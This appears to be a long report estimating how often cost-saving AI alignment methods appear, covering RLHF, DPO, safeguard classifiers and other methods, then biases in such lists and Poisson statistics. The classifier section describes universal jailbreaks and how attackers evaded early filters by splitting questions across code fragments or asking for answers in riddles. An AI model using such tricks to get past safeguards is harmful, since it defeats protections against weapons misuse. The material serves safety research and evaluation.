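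AI labels have since become much cheaper. According to the textbook, one costs less than a cent in 2026, at least a hundred times less than a human label. The textbook recommends trying AI feedback first, but predicts that larger projects will eventually add human feedback. Human judgements vary a lot from person to person, but this variation tends to average out over many labels, while a model's bias does not because the model makes the same mistake every time. For this reason, the statistical review treats the gap between AI and human preferences as the main open question.

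### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is awkward to run because the language model has to generate answers throughout the reinforcement learning and the process is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that the reward model and the reinforcement learning were both unnecessary. DPO trains the language model directly on the same human comparisons.

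It starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to find a model π that earns a high reward without straying too far from the starting model π_ref:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is a question, y an answer and r the reward. The second term measures how far the two models' answers differ, and β sets the penalty for that. Mathematicians already knew the formula for the best possible π. Turned around, it expresses the reward in terms of the model:

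$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An answer therefore has a high reward if the trained model is much more likely to give it than the starting model was. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. But the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels out. What remains is a quantity that ordinary training can minimise:

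$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the sigmoid curve. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It makes the largest changes where the model currently has the two in the wrong order.

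In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and answering in dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues call it "computationally lightweight", and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. But there is no agreed figure for how much it saves.

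In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computing as training on example answers. DPO resembles training on example answers, but it processes two answers to each question and also runs the starting model, so it might take 2.7 times as much computing for the same number of examples. On those assumptions, DPO would cut the computing for the reinforcement learning step by a factor of roughly four or five.

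However, the step is a small part of the total computing, and DPO does not reduce the number of human comparisons. Its larger saving is probably in engineers' time, which nobody has measured. Meta used DPO in 2024 for Llama 3, a leading openly available model, so the idea passes the middle rule's test of use. It passes the saving test only provisionally, and it has the weakest case of the four ideas in the middle count.

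Its advantage may also have narrowed by 2026. Developers now train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, usually with reinforcement learning. A developer that already runs reinforcement learning saves less by avoiding it when training on human preferences.

### Safeguard classifiers

The usual way to stop a model from helping with dangerous work is to train it to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field, so someone without expertise could use it to get reliable help with every step of making a weapon.

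*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) added two smaller models as filters. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, repeatedly estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops it if the estimate gets too high.

The developer trains the filters on artificial examples. The developer first writes a list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generates requests and answers of both kinds, and software creates variations by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the list and generates more examples, without paying people to write or label them.

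Anthropic, where the researchers worked, invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version blocked over 95 per cent of a set of artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the main model alone. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reports that attackers found one universal jailbreak in a later public challenge.

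This idea raised costs at first, but it counts because it made affordable a level of protection that refusal training had not reached. It belongs among alignment methods because this report defines alignment to include making a system do what its developer intends, and because Sharma and colleagues expect that the method could also catch misbehaviour by the model itself. Some people would instead call it protection against misuse and leave it out.

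Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter safeguards that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These include the classifiers, so adoption took only four months. Anthropic accepted an overhead of 23.7 per cent for this model, although that is more than twice the level that Jan Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

The overhead then fell quickly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs:

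| Design | Computing overhead, first design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by attackers | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and filter together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

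With the first design, an attacker could hide a question in fragments across a computer program, or ask for the answer in riddles, so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. The second design checked the two together, which solved much of this problem but cost 50 per cent more.

The third design saves money because most requests are harmless. Every exchange goes through a filter that costs a third as much as the main filter, and only the most suspicious tenth go on to the main one. The average cost per exchange is therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the main filter costs.

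In the fourth design, the first filter is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. The main model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes on 5.5 per cent of exchanges, which reduces the average compute per exchange to about 0.055 of a full check, an eighth of what the third design uses.

The paper's headline claim is a fortyfold cost reduction compared with the expensive second design. Compared with the first design, the saving is about 29-fold. Some of this was ordinary engineering, since a newer model and a better pipeline alone cut the cost of the main filter to a third. Without that improvement, the new ideas would have reduced costs a little under tenfold. The new overhead is 3.5 per cent of the first design's, which was 23.7 per cent of running costs, so it comes to 0.8 per cent. That agrees with Anthropic's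 figure of about 1 per cent.

The evidence that the fourth design is also safer is weaker than it looks. At the first design's rate, attackers would find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between tests. The drop in refusals is also easy to overstate. The often-quoted fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent starts from the 2025 system, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first design already had a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent.

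Safeguard classifiers easily meet the middle rule and nearly meet the strict one. OpenAI also uses a two-stage system, in which a fast first filter looks for dangerous topics such as biology. If a third leading developer has made such filters standard practice, the strict count should rise to 3.

### Four ideas without a measured saving

**Sparse autoencoders (2023).** A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what the model is doing by looking at units one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the model's activity as a mixture of a few features from a very long list. Many of the features correspond to things people can recognise, such as a place name or a programming error. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that this worked on small language models, and others soon extended it to large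 ones. Supporters claim that it makes affordable a kind of inspection that was previously too expensive, which is enough for the lenient rule. Nobody has published the cost of an inspection with and without it. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that simpler probes were better at detecting harmful intent, and reduced its work on the method. Cunningham and colleagues also chose linear probes for their filter, although they cite other work that builds classifiers from autoencoder features.

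**Deliberative alignment (December 2024).** OpenAI taught the text of its safety rules to its reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models learn to recall the relevant rule and apply it to each case. OpenAI needed no human-written answers for this, but constitutional AI had already done without human labels for harm, and OpenAI has not shown how much its method saves by comparison. The method also makes the models think for longer, which costs money at every use. The idea passes the middle rule's test for use but fails its test for savings. One could reasonably treat it as a refinement of AI feedback and merge the two.

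**Reading a model's written reasoning (2025).** A person or another model can look for signs of misbehaviour in what a reasoning model writes before it answers. This is much cheaper than studying the model's internal activity, though no one has published a figure for the difference. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this check had become less reliable for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model.

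**Filtering dangerous material from training data (2025).** Developers usually let a model learn everything in its training text, then train it to withhold the dangerous parts. Anyone who can download the model may be able to undo that with a little further training. Removing the dangerous text first leaves much less to recover. Companies had filtered some data before, but in 2025 researchers trained models with and without the material and found that the filtered ones resisted this retraining far better. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user puts into the prompt. Filtering is the most likely of the four to move up to the middle rule, because it seems to achieve something that later training could not. But the clearest tests used small research models, and nobody has published a cost comparison for a leading model.

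### Too young to judge

Some promising ideas appeared only in 2026, after the window closed. One is the combination of probe and filter. Its parts are older, and Anthropic had already reported in 2025 that a filter could reuse the main model's computation with little loss of accuracy. But the full design, with its results on live traffic and against human attackers, dates from January 2026. It would count as a separate idea under the rule for successive steps, because it saves much more than twofold compared with earlier classifiers. Dating it to 2025 would add one to both the middle and the lenient counts.

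Another is alignment pretraining, which adds text about well-behaved AI systems to the original training data. The statistical review describes a third, which uses a small number of good human labels to correct the bias in a large number of AI labels. If it works at scale, it could remove much of the remaining need for human raters. Nobody knows yet which of these ideas developers will adopt widely, so the list excludes them.

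### The counts

The working counts stay at 2 (strict), 4 (middle) and 8 (lenient), but several of the decisions behind them could have gone the other way. The strict count would be 1 if RLHF dated from before 2016, and 3 if another developer's classifiers qualified. The middle count could fall to 2 if RLHF and DPO were excluded, or rise to 6 if data filtering were included and the cheaper classifiers were dated to 2025. The lenient count could be as low as 6, if deliberative alignment were also merged with AI feedback, or as high as 9.

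| Idea | First stated; in use | Cost or protection before | Cost or protection after | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | 2017; 2022 | About 1,000 times the human input | Feedback on under 1% of interactions; $36 of labour for an Atari game | Strict |
| AI feedback guided by written principles | 2022; 2023 | $0.67 per human label | $0.06 per AI label in 2023; under $0.01 in 2026 | Strict |
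| Direct preference optimisation | 2023; 2024 | Separate reward model and reinforcement learning | Neither needed; perhaps a fourth or fifth of the computing for this step, unmeasured | Middle, provisionally |
| Safeguard classifiers | January 2025; May 2025 | Main model refused 14% of test jailbreaks | Over 95% blocked, for 23.7% more computing; about 1% more with the 2026 design | Middle |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | Inspection of single units | No cost figure | Lenient |
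| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | Human-written answers or AI feedback | No cost figure | Lenient |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | 2025 | Study of internal activity | No cost figure | Lenient |
| Filtering training data | 2025 | Refusal training that others could undo | No comparison of costs | Lenient |

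## How hindsight and selection distort the list

Anyone who lists the important ideas of the past ten years already knows which ones succeeded. That knowledge affects which ideas come to mind and how impressive they look. The list also misses ideas whose value nobody has noticed yet. The counts of 2, 4 and 8 may therefore be wrong in ways that a better definition would not fix. Some of these errors make the rate look too low and others too high.

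### Ideas that never spread

People can only list ideas they have heard of, and they mostly hear of ideas that spread. Judging a whole group by its survivors is called survivorship bias. The historian Edgerton, in *Crucial but humble advances are ignored by academic research*, finds this bias in the usual accounts of technology, which focus on novelties and leave out most of what people used. His example is Nazi Germany, whose armed forces depended more on horses than on the V-2 rocket.

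Merit is only one reason an idea spreads. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) summarises older research on how scientists receive new work. That research found that quality mattered most, but the author's reputation also mattered, and when two scientists claimed the same discovery, the more eminent one tended to get the credit.

Owning a leading model also helps a group get its ideas counted. At least five of the eight ideas on the lenient list came wholly or partly from OpenAI or Anthropic. This is unsurprising, since both companies employ many good researchers, but they can also put a method into a product within months, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, whereas a university group has to persuade a company to try its method. Direct preference optimisation, from Stanford University, shows that this can work. A method that no developer tries cannot pass the middle rule, however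 much it would have saved.

Survivorship therefore lowers the count. If only half of the methods that would have passed the middle rule ever got a proper trial, the true count would be 8, not the 4 on the list. Nobody knows the real fraction, because finding it would require testing the neglected methods. The undercount matters less for most planning than it seems to, since an idea that nobody adopts saves no money. It matters more to anyone who could fund those tests, because some useful ideas may already be published.

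Successful products can also inflate the count. ChatGPT made RLHF famous, and it is easy to credit RLHF with everything people liked about the product. The saving tests in the counting rules limit this error, but only where someone has measured the saving.

### Winners look obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was more likely all along than it had seemed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003) describes the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper.

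Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He also listed four possible outcomes, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. He randomly divided the students into five groups of about 20. One group didn't learn which outcome had occurred. Each of the other four read an extra sentence giving a different outcome as the true one, so three of those groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

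Students who had read that the British won gave them a 57.2 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33.8 per cent among students who had not read an outcome. False reports also raised estimates. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome a 38.4 per cent chance, compared with 21.3 per cent among those who had not read an outcome. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. In all of them, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. On average, reporting an outcome about doubled the odds that students gave it, and the effect tended to be stronger for outcomes that had looked unlikely.

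Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the average gain was still 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed how people who did not know the outcome would answer, and the gain was 8.7 points. Neither figure differed significantly from the original 10.8, so students who tried to ignore what they knew mostly failed.

FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat the work, with mixed results. One from 2021, with 890 people, found a clear effect averaging 0.60 standard deviations, but two others, from 2024 and 2025, failed. The bias is probably real, but its size in any new setting is uncertain.

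Hindsight could lower the count of alignment ideas. Once a method is routine, it looks obvious, and a person compiling the list may not consider it a real advance. The three counting rules avoid this problem because none of them depends on whether an idea was surprising. But hindsight also affects arguments about what would have happened anyway. Christiano may well be right that someone was bound to develop RLHF, but it might look inevitable to him now even if it wasn't.

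The larger danger is in forecasting. Suppose researchers are working on ten ideas, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, so the expected number of successes is one. Someone who looks back at past winners and doubles their odds, from 1:9 to 2:9, would think such ideas had about an 18 per cent chance each, and would expect 1.8 successes from the current ten. The forecast nearly doubles, although the count of past ideas is unchanged.

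### Ideas that people recognise late

Researchers who study citations use the term "sleeping beauties" for papers that go almost unnoticed for years before people start to use them. In the best-known large study, Ke and colleagues (2015) looked at 22 million papers, using a measure that doesn't require a fixed definition of how long a paper must go unnoticed. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then added up how far below that line the paper stayed in between, giving extra weight to years with few citations. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero. A paper with no citations in its first ten years and a peak of 20 in its eleventh scores 90.

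Lin, Evans and Wu (2021), in *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord*, report that Ke and colleagues saw clear late recognition in the top 0.1 per cent of papers. An earlier study by Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield found it in only 0.01 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the earlier study missed many cases because it covered only papers published before 1980.

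Important ideas are a tiny fraction of all papers, so even a group as small as 0.1 per cent could include many of them. Lin and colleagues tested this using a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing its sources. A high score suggests that the work started something new. Papers that combined unusual sources were nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to be disruptive, and their scores took ten years or more to settle. A list made too early may therefore miss the most original ideas in particular. However, the correlation between unusual sources and disruption is weak, at only 0.05.

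Garfield came to doubt that late recognition was important. He and Glänzel studied about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. Mir and Ausloos point out that one of Garfield's own papers was an exception. His 1980 paper introduced the term "delayed recognition", but other researchers cited it only ten times in its first 25 years.

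The time between an idea's first statement and general agreement that it mattered is the recognition lag. To correct for it, we need to assume how the lags vary. The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution, in which an idea that people have not yet recognised has the same chance of recognition every year. If the average lag is τ years, people will have recognised a share 1 − e^(−a/τ) of the ideas that are *a* years old. Someone who makes a list at the end of 2026 sees the ideas from 2016 to 2025 when they are between 1 and 11 years old. Adding up the recognised share over those ages gives the number of years that effectively count:

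$$T_{\text{eff}} = \int_1^{11}\left(1-e^{-a/\tau}\right)da = 10-\tau\left(e^{-1/\tau}-e^{-11/\tau}\right)$$

If people take 3 years on average to recognise an idea, they would have recognised 97 per cent of the ideas from the start of 2016 but only 28 per cent of those from the end of 2025. The ten years therefore count as about 7.9 years of complete records, which raises the rate for the strict count of 2 from 0.20 to 2 ÷ 7.9 = 0.25 ideas a year. If recognition took 8 years on average, the corrected rate would be double the original.

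| Average recognition lag | Years that effectively count | Strict rate (2 ideas) | Middle rate (4 ideas) | Lenient rate (8 ideas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 years | 7.9 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 4.5 years | 6.8 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| 8 years | 5.0 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.61 |

The candidates provide a rough estimate of the lag. An idea cannot pass the strict or middle rule until a developer uses it, so under those rules the lag is at least the time to adoption. Among the four ideas in the middle count, that time was about five years for one, one year for two, and four months for the other, an average of less than two years. This average is too low because it includes only ideas that have already been adopted. A method from 2023 that needs six years will not appear on any list until 2029. Allowing for this raises the best estimate to about 4.5 years, but with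 only four cases, an average of two years fits almost as well as an average of ten.

Citation records suggest a shorter lag. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko, 2020) covers pairs of papers that other papers cite together, which can mark a new combination of ideas. Of 51,613 pairs that became popular, 1,196 (2.3 per cent) had first spent at least ten years almost unused, half of them for 14 years or more. If the lags were exponentially distributed, this would imply an average of about 2.7 years, whereas an average of 8 years would leave 29 per cent of pairs unused after ten years. But a pair stopped counting as unused once three papers cited it in a single year, which falls far short of general agreement that it mattered. An average of 3 years is therefore more plausible than 8 for the lenient rule, which requires only later research, though it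 may be too short for the strict rule, which requires wide use.

### Praise that comes too early

Seven of the eight candidates date from 2022 or later, even though slow recognition should leave recent ideas underrepresented. If ideas arrived at a constant rate and took an average of 3 years to be recognised, only about one list in 700 would have at least seven of its eight ideas in the last four years. Choosing 2022 as the dividing line after seeing the dates makes this result look somewhat more surprising than it is, but the pattern is still strong.

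Growth in the field could partly explain why so many ideas on the list are recent. Some useful methods from 2016 to 2021 may also be so ordinary now that nobody thinks to list them. List-makers may also overrate new ideas, because a new method gets attention when it appears but its failures take time to find. Among the candidates, problems emerged with both sparse autoencoders and reading models' written reasoning within about two years.

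The same problem affects lists that cover thousands of years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Stone to Silicon* (2008) ranks the 25 most important innovations in history by their effect on human life multiplied by the number of people affected. It acknowledges that the list may seem to favour newer innovations. The formula does favour them, because far more people are alive today than in any earlier century.

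Late recognition lowers the count for recent years, while early praise raises it. Suppose a quarter of the ideas on the lenient list turn out not to have saved anything, which would cut the list from 8 to 6. With an average recognition lag of 3 years, the corrected rate is 6 ÷ 7.9 = 0.76 a year, close to the original 0.80. The quarter is only illustrative, but the example shows that correcting for lag alone could make the lenient rate less accurate. Early praise distorts the strict rate much less, because several companies have to find a method worth paying for before it counts, so the strict rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

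### Huebner's 7,200 innovations

The best-known attempt to measure a rate of innovation from a historical list is Jonathan Huebner's *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). It uses *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events. Huebner took the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by the world's population. This gives a rate per person, which can fall while the number of innovations rises.

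Huebner compared two theories. If technology has no limit, each advance should make the next one easier, and the rate should grow exponentially. If there is a limit to what is worth developing, the rate should rise, peak about halfway to the limit and then fall, in the shape of a bell. He adjusted the bell for growing population and fitted it to the data from 1453 to 2003:

$$r = 15.11\,P^{0.3078}\exp\!\left\{-0.00001732\left[P^{0.3078}(t-1832)\right]^2\right\}$$

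Here r is the number of events per billion people in year t, and P is the population in billions. The curve peaks in 1873. In 2024 it falls below the highest rate of the Dark Ages, 3 events per billion people a year. Huebner estimated that humanity had reached 85 per cent of the economic limit of technology by 2004 and would reach 95 per cent in 2038. He did not claim to know exactly when the rate would reach a given level, and he suggested that the limit might be the human brain rather than economics.

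As a check, he divided the number of US patents granted to residents by the US population, and found that this rate peaked in 1916. He also argued that his method understated the decline, because the book's recent entries included more small improvements. For example, the book listed 37 events connected with space shuttle missions from 1981 to 2003, although the first flight was the real novelty.

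Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, collected replies to Huebner for *New Scientist*. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who argues that technology advances exponentially, said the list was arbitrary and could not measure innovation. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler wanted to track capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computing. He said that some of these had grown exponentially and others had not. John Smart, who headed a foundation that studies accelerating change, accepted Huebner's findings but thought the list missed unseen progress, such as the computing used to design a modern car. Huebner replied that developments that historians of technology miss are probably minor. The physicist Theodore Modis agreed that exponential growth could not last, but he expected a long, slow decline with as much change still to come as there had been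 so far.

The evidence on recognition lag suggests that historians often do not recognise important events soon after they happen, although Huebner's reply to Smart assumes that they do. If recognition took 20 years on average, a book published in 2004 would include only about a third of the important events from the 1990s. It would still include over 90 per cent of those from before 1950, so slow recognition cannot explain why the rate was already falling in the early twentieth century.

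Much of that fall comes from population growth. Huebner's formula gives about 20 events in 1873 and 36 in 2000, so the yearly total rose even as the rate per person fell. His forecast for 2024 also depends heavily on the bell curve, which has to fall towards zero.

Patents are a useful comparison because the patent office records each one when it grants it, so historians do not have to recognise it later. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports that patents per person had fallen to half their peak by 1985 but recovered to 75 per cent of it by 1999. According to Smart, they reached 95 per cent in the newest data. This weakens the case for a continuing decline, although changes in patent law make it hard to compare years that are far apart.

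Although 2024 has passed, the forecast is still hard to test, because a historian counting that year's important developments today would face the same lag in recognizing them.

### What two lists can reveal

One way to estimate how many ideas a list-maker missed is to have someone else make a separate list and compare the two. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch more and see how many have marks. If most of the second catch has marks, the first catch must have included most of the fish.

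Suppose one researcher lists 6 cost-changing ideas and another lists 5, and 3 ideas are on both lists. Together they have named 6 + 5 − 3 = 8. The second researcher found 3 of the first one's 6 ideas, or half. If that researcher finds half of all such ideas, the 5 on the second list imply a total of 10. This simple estimate tends to be wrong for small samples, so statisticians often use Chapman's formula:

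$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1=\frac{7\times 6}{4}-1=9.5$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared ideas. The two researchers have probably missed one or two ideas between them. The estimate has a standard error of about 1.8, which is larger than the number of missing ideas.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every idea is equally easy to find. Copying violates the first assumption and lowers the estimate. Suppose the second researcher replaces one of their own ideas with one from the first list. The lists now share 4 ideas, and the estimate falls from 9.5 to 7.4. If the second researcher copies all five entries, the estimate falls to 6, which would suggest that no ideas are missing.

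Fame can also make the estimate too low, even without any copying, because both researchers will think of RLHF and neither may have heard of a good method from a small laboratory. The estimate will be too high if the researchers have different specialities. If one mainly knows training methods and the other mainly knows how to inspect a model's internal activity, their lists might have only one idea in common, and the estimate would rise to 20.

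This makes agreement between lists hard to interpret. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that a later researcher compared Huebner's index with numbers from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* and found a correlation of 0.865. The correlation is some evidence against Kurzweil's charge that the list was arbitrary, but two compilers may also agree because they relied on the same older histories.

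Nobody seems to have made two independent lists of alignment ideas. It would take little work, perhaps with one person working from companies' reports on their models and the other from academic conferences. Neither could list an idea whose value nobody has recognised yet, so the result would still need a correction for recognition lag.

### Agreeing on the rules in advance

Fixing a rule in advance helps only if the rule is clear enough for others to apply. Forecasting websites offer some examples of such rules, because they have to decide which forecasts were right.

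In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people. According to *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the company gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured. Users of Manifold, a website where people mainly bet play money on future events, could then bet on *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, which covered the period up to the end of 2026.

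The user who wrote the question wanted a breakthrough about as important for alignment as the transformer was for deep learning. One of several examples was to find the part of GPT-3 that does addition, explain how it develops in training and edit it to make chosen errors. Another was to "solve polysemanticity", where single units respond to several unrelated things. The writer would also count anything else they recognised as a breakthrough on seeing it. They admitted that this rule was subjective and promised not to bet.

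Commenters disagreed widely about what this meant. One thought the comparison with the transformer set such a high bar that the team could produce something better than RLHF and still fall short. Another thought none of the listed examples was as important as the transformer. A third said explaining addition would be impressive but would do little to solve alignment. Someone also asked whether any existing work, such as constitutional AI, would have qualified at the time. That was a good test of the rule, because if people can't apply a definition to known cases, they won't be able to use it to judge new ones.

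Nobody had to decide, because the rule said the answer would be no if the team broke up before announcing a breakthrough. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Manifold records that the question, which had attracted 163 traders, resolved as NO on 17 May. A researcher who used this answer to estimate how often breakthroughs occur would be counting a company reorganisation as evidence.

Other questions had different ways of settling disputes. Manifold's *Will OpenAI + an AI alignment organization announce a major breakthrough*, which covered 2024, allowed for polls and then an outside judge if people disagreed. It could have resolved at 50 per cent, but it resolved NO. Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* relied on the opinion of one well-known pessimist. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* depends on a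 statement by the company, and forecasters gave it a 1 per cent chance in June 2026. A named judge or a company announcement makes a question easy to resolve, but the answer then depends on the judge's standards or the company's interest in publicity.

The strict, middle and lenient rules avoid some of these problems because they classify ideas by cost, but they were written after those ideas appeared. They can therefore protect a count of the next ten years against hindsight and selection much better than the count of the last ten.

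### Raters who don't know, and a running register

Fischhoff's results suggest that telling raters to forget what happened does little good. His instruction to ignore the outcome removed only 1.6 of the 10.8 percentage points. The raters would have to be people who did not know the outcome. Such people were easy to find for an obscure war in Nepal, but every alignment researcher knows how RLHF turned out.

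Researchers from another field could judge old papers with the names removed and the eventual winners mixed among forgotten papers from the same years. They would be less likely to recognise the winners, but also worse at estimating how much a method might save. A language model trained only on text from before 2017 could also rate the papers, if no later text had slipped into its training data.

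Blind rating could also reduce survivorship bias if the papers came from a random sample and not from a list of famous ones. The sample would have to be large. If one paper in 500 contains an idea that makes alignment much cheaper, a random sample of 200 has a 67 per cent chance of containing none.

A running register would deal with more of the distortions. Each year a panel would record promising new ideas, how much each might save and the evidence so far. It would review every entry after one, three, five and ten years, and would never delete the failures. The register would show how many praised ideas came to nothing and how long the others took to catch on, so nobody would have to guess the average lag. The panel would still overlook some ideas at first, but it could add them later and record the delay.

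The main drawback of a register is the wait. If the average recognition lag is 8 years, ten years of entries would need most of another decade to settle. But a register can also include judgements that were recorded years ago. The newsletter *AI Alignment Breakthroughs this Week* scored new results in October 2023, before anyone could know how they would turn out. Someone could now check whether the items with high scores did better than the rest. If the average lag is 3 years, about 63 per cent of the ideas from that month that will ever be recognised should have been by now.

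## From a handful of events to a rate

The counts of 2, 4 and 8 ideas in ten years give rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 a year. But another decade with the same underlying rate could easily have produced a different number. If we model the arrivals as a Poisson process, we can calculate how much the count could vary by chance.

### How likely each count is

Suppose that ideas arrive at a rate of λ a year, and divide a record of T years into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λT/n of containing an idea, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). The same reasoning gives the chance of exactly k ideas:

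$$P(k \mid \lambda, T) = \frac{(\lambda T)^k}{k!}\,e^{-\lambda T}$$

If the true rate is 0.4 a year, we expect 4 ideas in ten years, but the chance of exactly 4 is only 20 per cent. The chance of 2 or fewer is 24 per cent, and the chance of 7 or more is 11 per cent.

To estimate the rate, we hold k fixed and find the λ that makes the observed count most likely. The logarithm of the formula is easier to maximize. It equals k log λ − λT plus terms that do not involve λ, and its slope, k/λ − T, is zero when λ = k/T. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore the number of ideas divided by the number of years.

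Other rates may fit almost as well. A count of 2 has a 27 per cent chance if the rate is 0.2, 18 per cent if it is 0.1, and 15 per cent if it is 0.4. We can therefore hardly use the strict count to tell a rate of 0.1 from one four times as high. It is much stronger evidence against a rate of 0.8, which would produce a count of 2 only 1 per cent of the time.

### Exact intervals

A 95 per cent confidence interval contains the rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The lower limit is the rate at which the chance of k or more ideas is 2.5 per cent, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of k or fewer is 2.5 per cent. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* tabulates the limits for counts up to 30. For 2 events they are 0.24 and 7.22, which we divide by ten to get yearly rates.

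| Rule | Ideas in ten years | Rate per year | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit | Average wait at the two limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.72 | 30 | 41 years; 1.4 years |
| Middle | 4 | 0.40 | 0.11 to 1.02 | 9.4 | 9 years; 1 year |
| Lenient | 8 | 0.80 | 0.35 to 1.58 | 4.6 | 2.9 years; 8 months |

Nobody has to find these limits by trial and error, because they come directly from the chi-square distribution, which any statistics program can compute:

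$$\lambda_{\text{low}} = \frac{\chi^2_{0.025,\;2k}}{2T}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{high}} = \frac{\chi^2_{0.975,\;2k+2}}{2T}$$

The interval is named after Garwood, who derived it. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (Porter, 2025) compares it with many newer intervals and still recommends it. Some alternatives are shorter, but their limits can jump or even move inwards as the confidence level rises.

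Garwood's interval is called exact because it contains the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that rate is. When the rate is low, the interval contains it even more often. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* points out that even a count of zero has an upper limit of 3.69 events. If the true rate is below 0.37 a year, the upper limit for ten years can therefore never be too low. Only the lower limit can be wrong, which happens at most 2.5 per cent of the time.

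The lower limit depends on the method. An approximate formula on the same McMaster page gives 0.05 to 0.73 for the strict rule, which more than doubles the lower limit but hardly changes the upper one. The common shortcut of taking the count plus or minus twice its square root doesn't work here, because for 2 ideas it gives −0.8 to 4.8, and a rate can't be negative.

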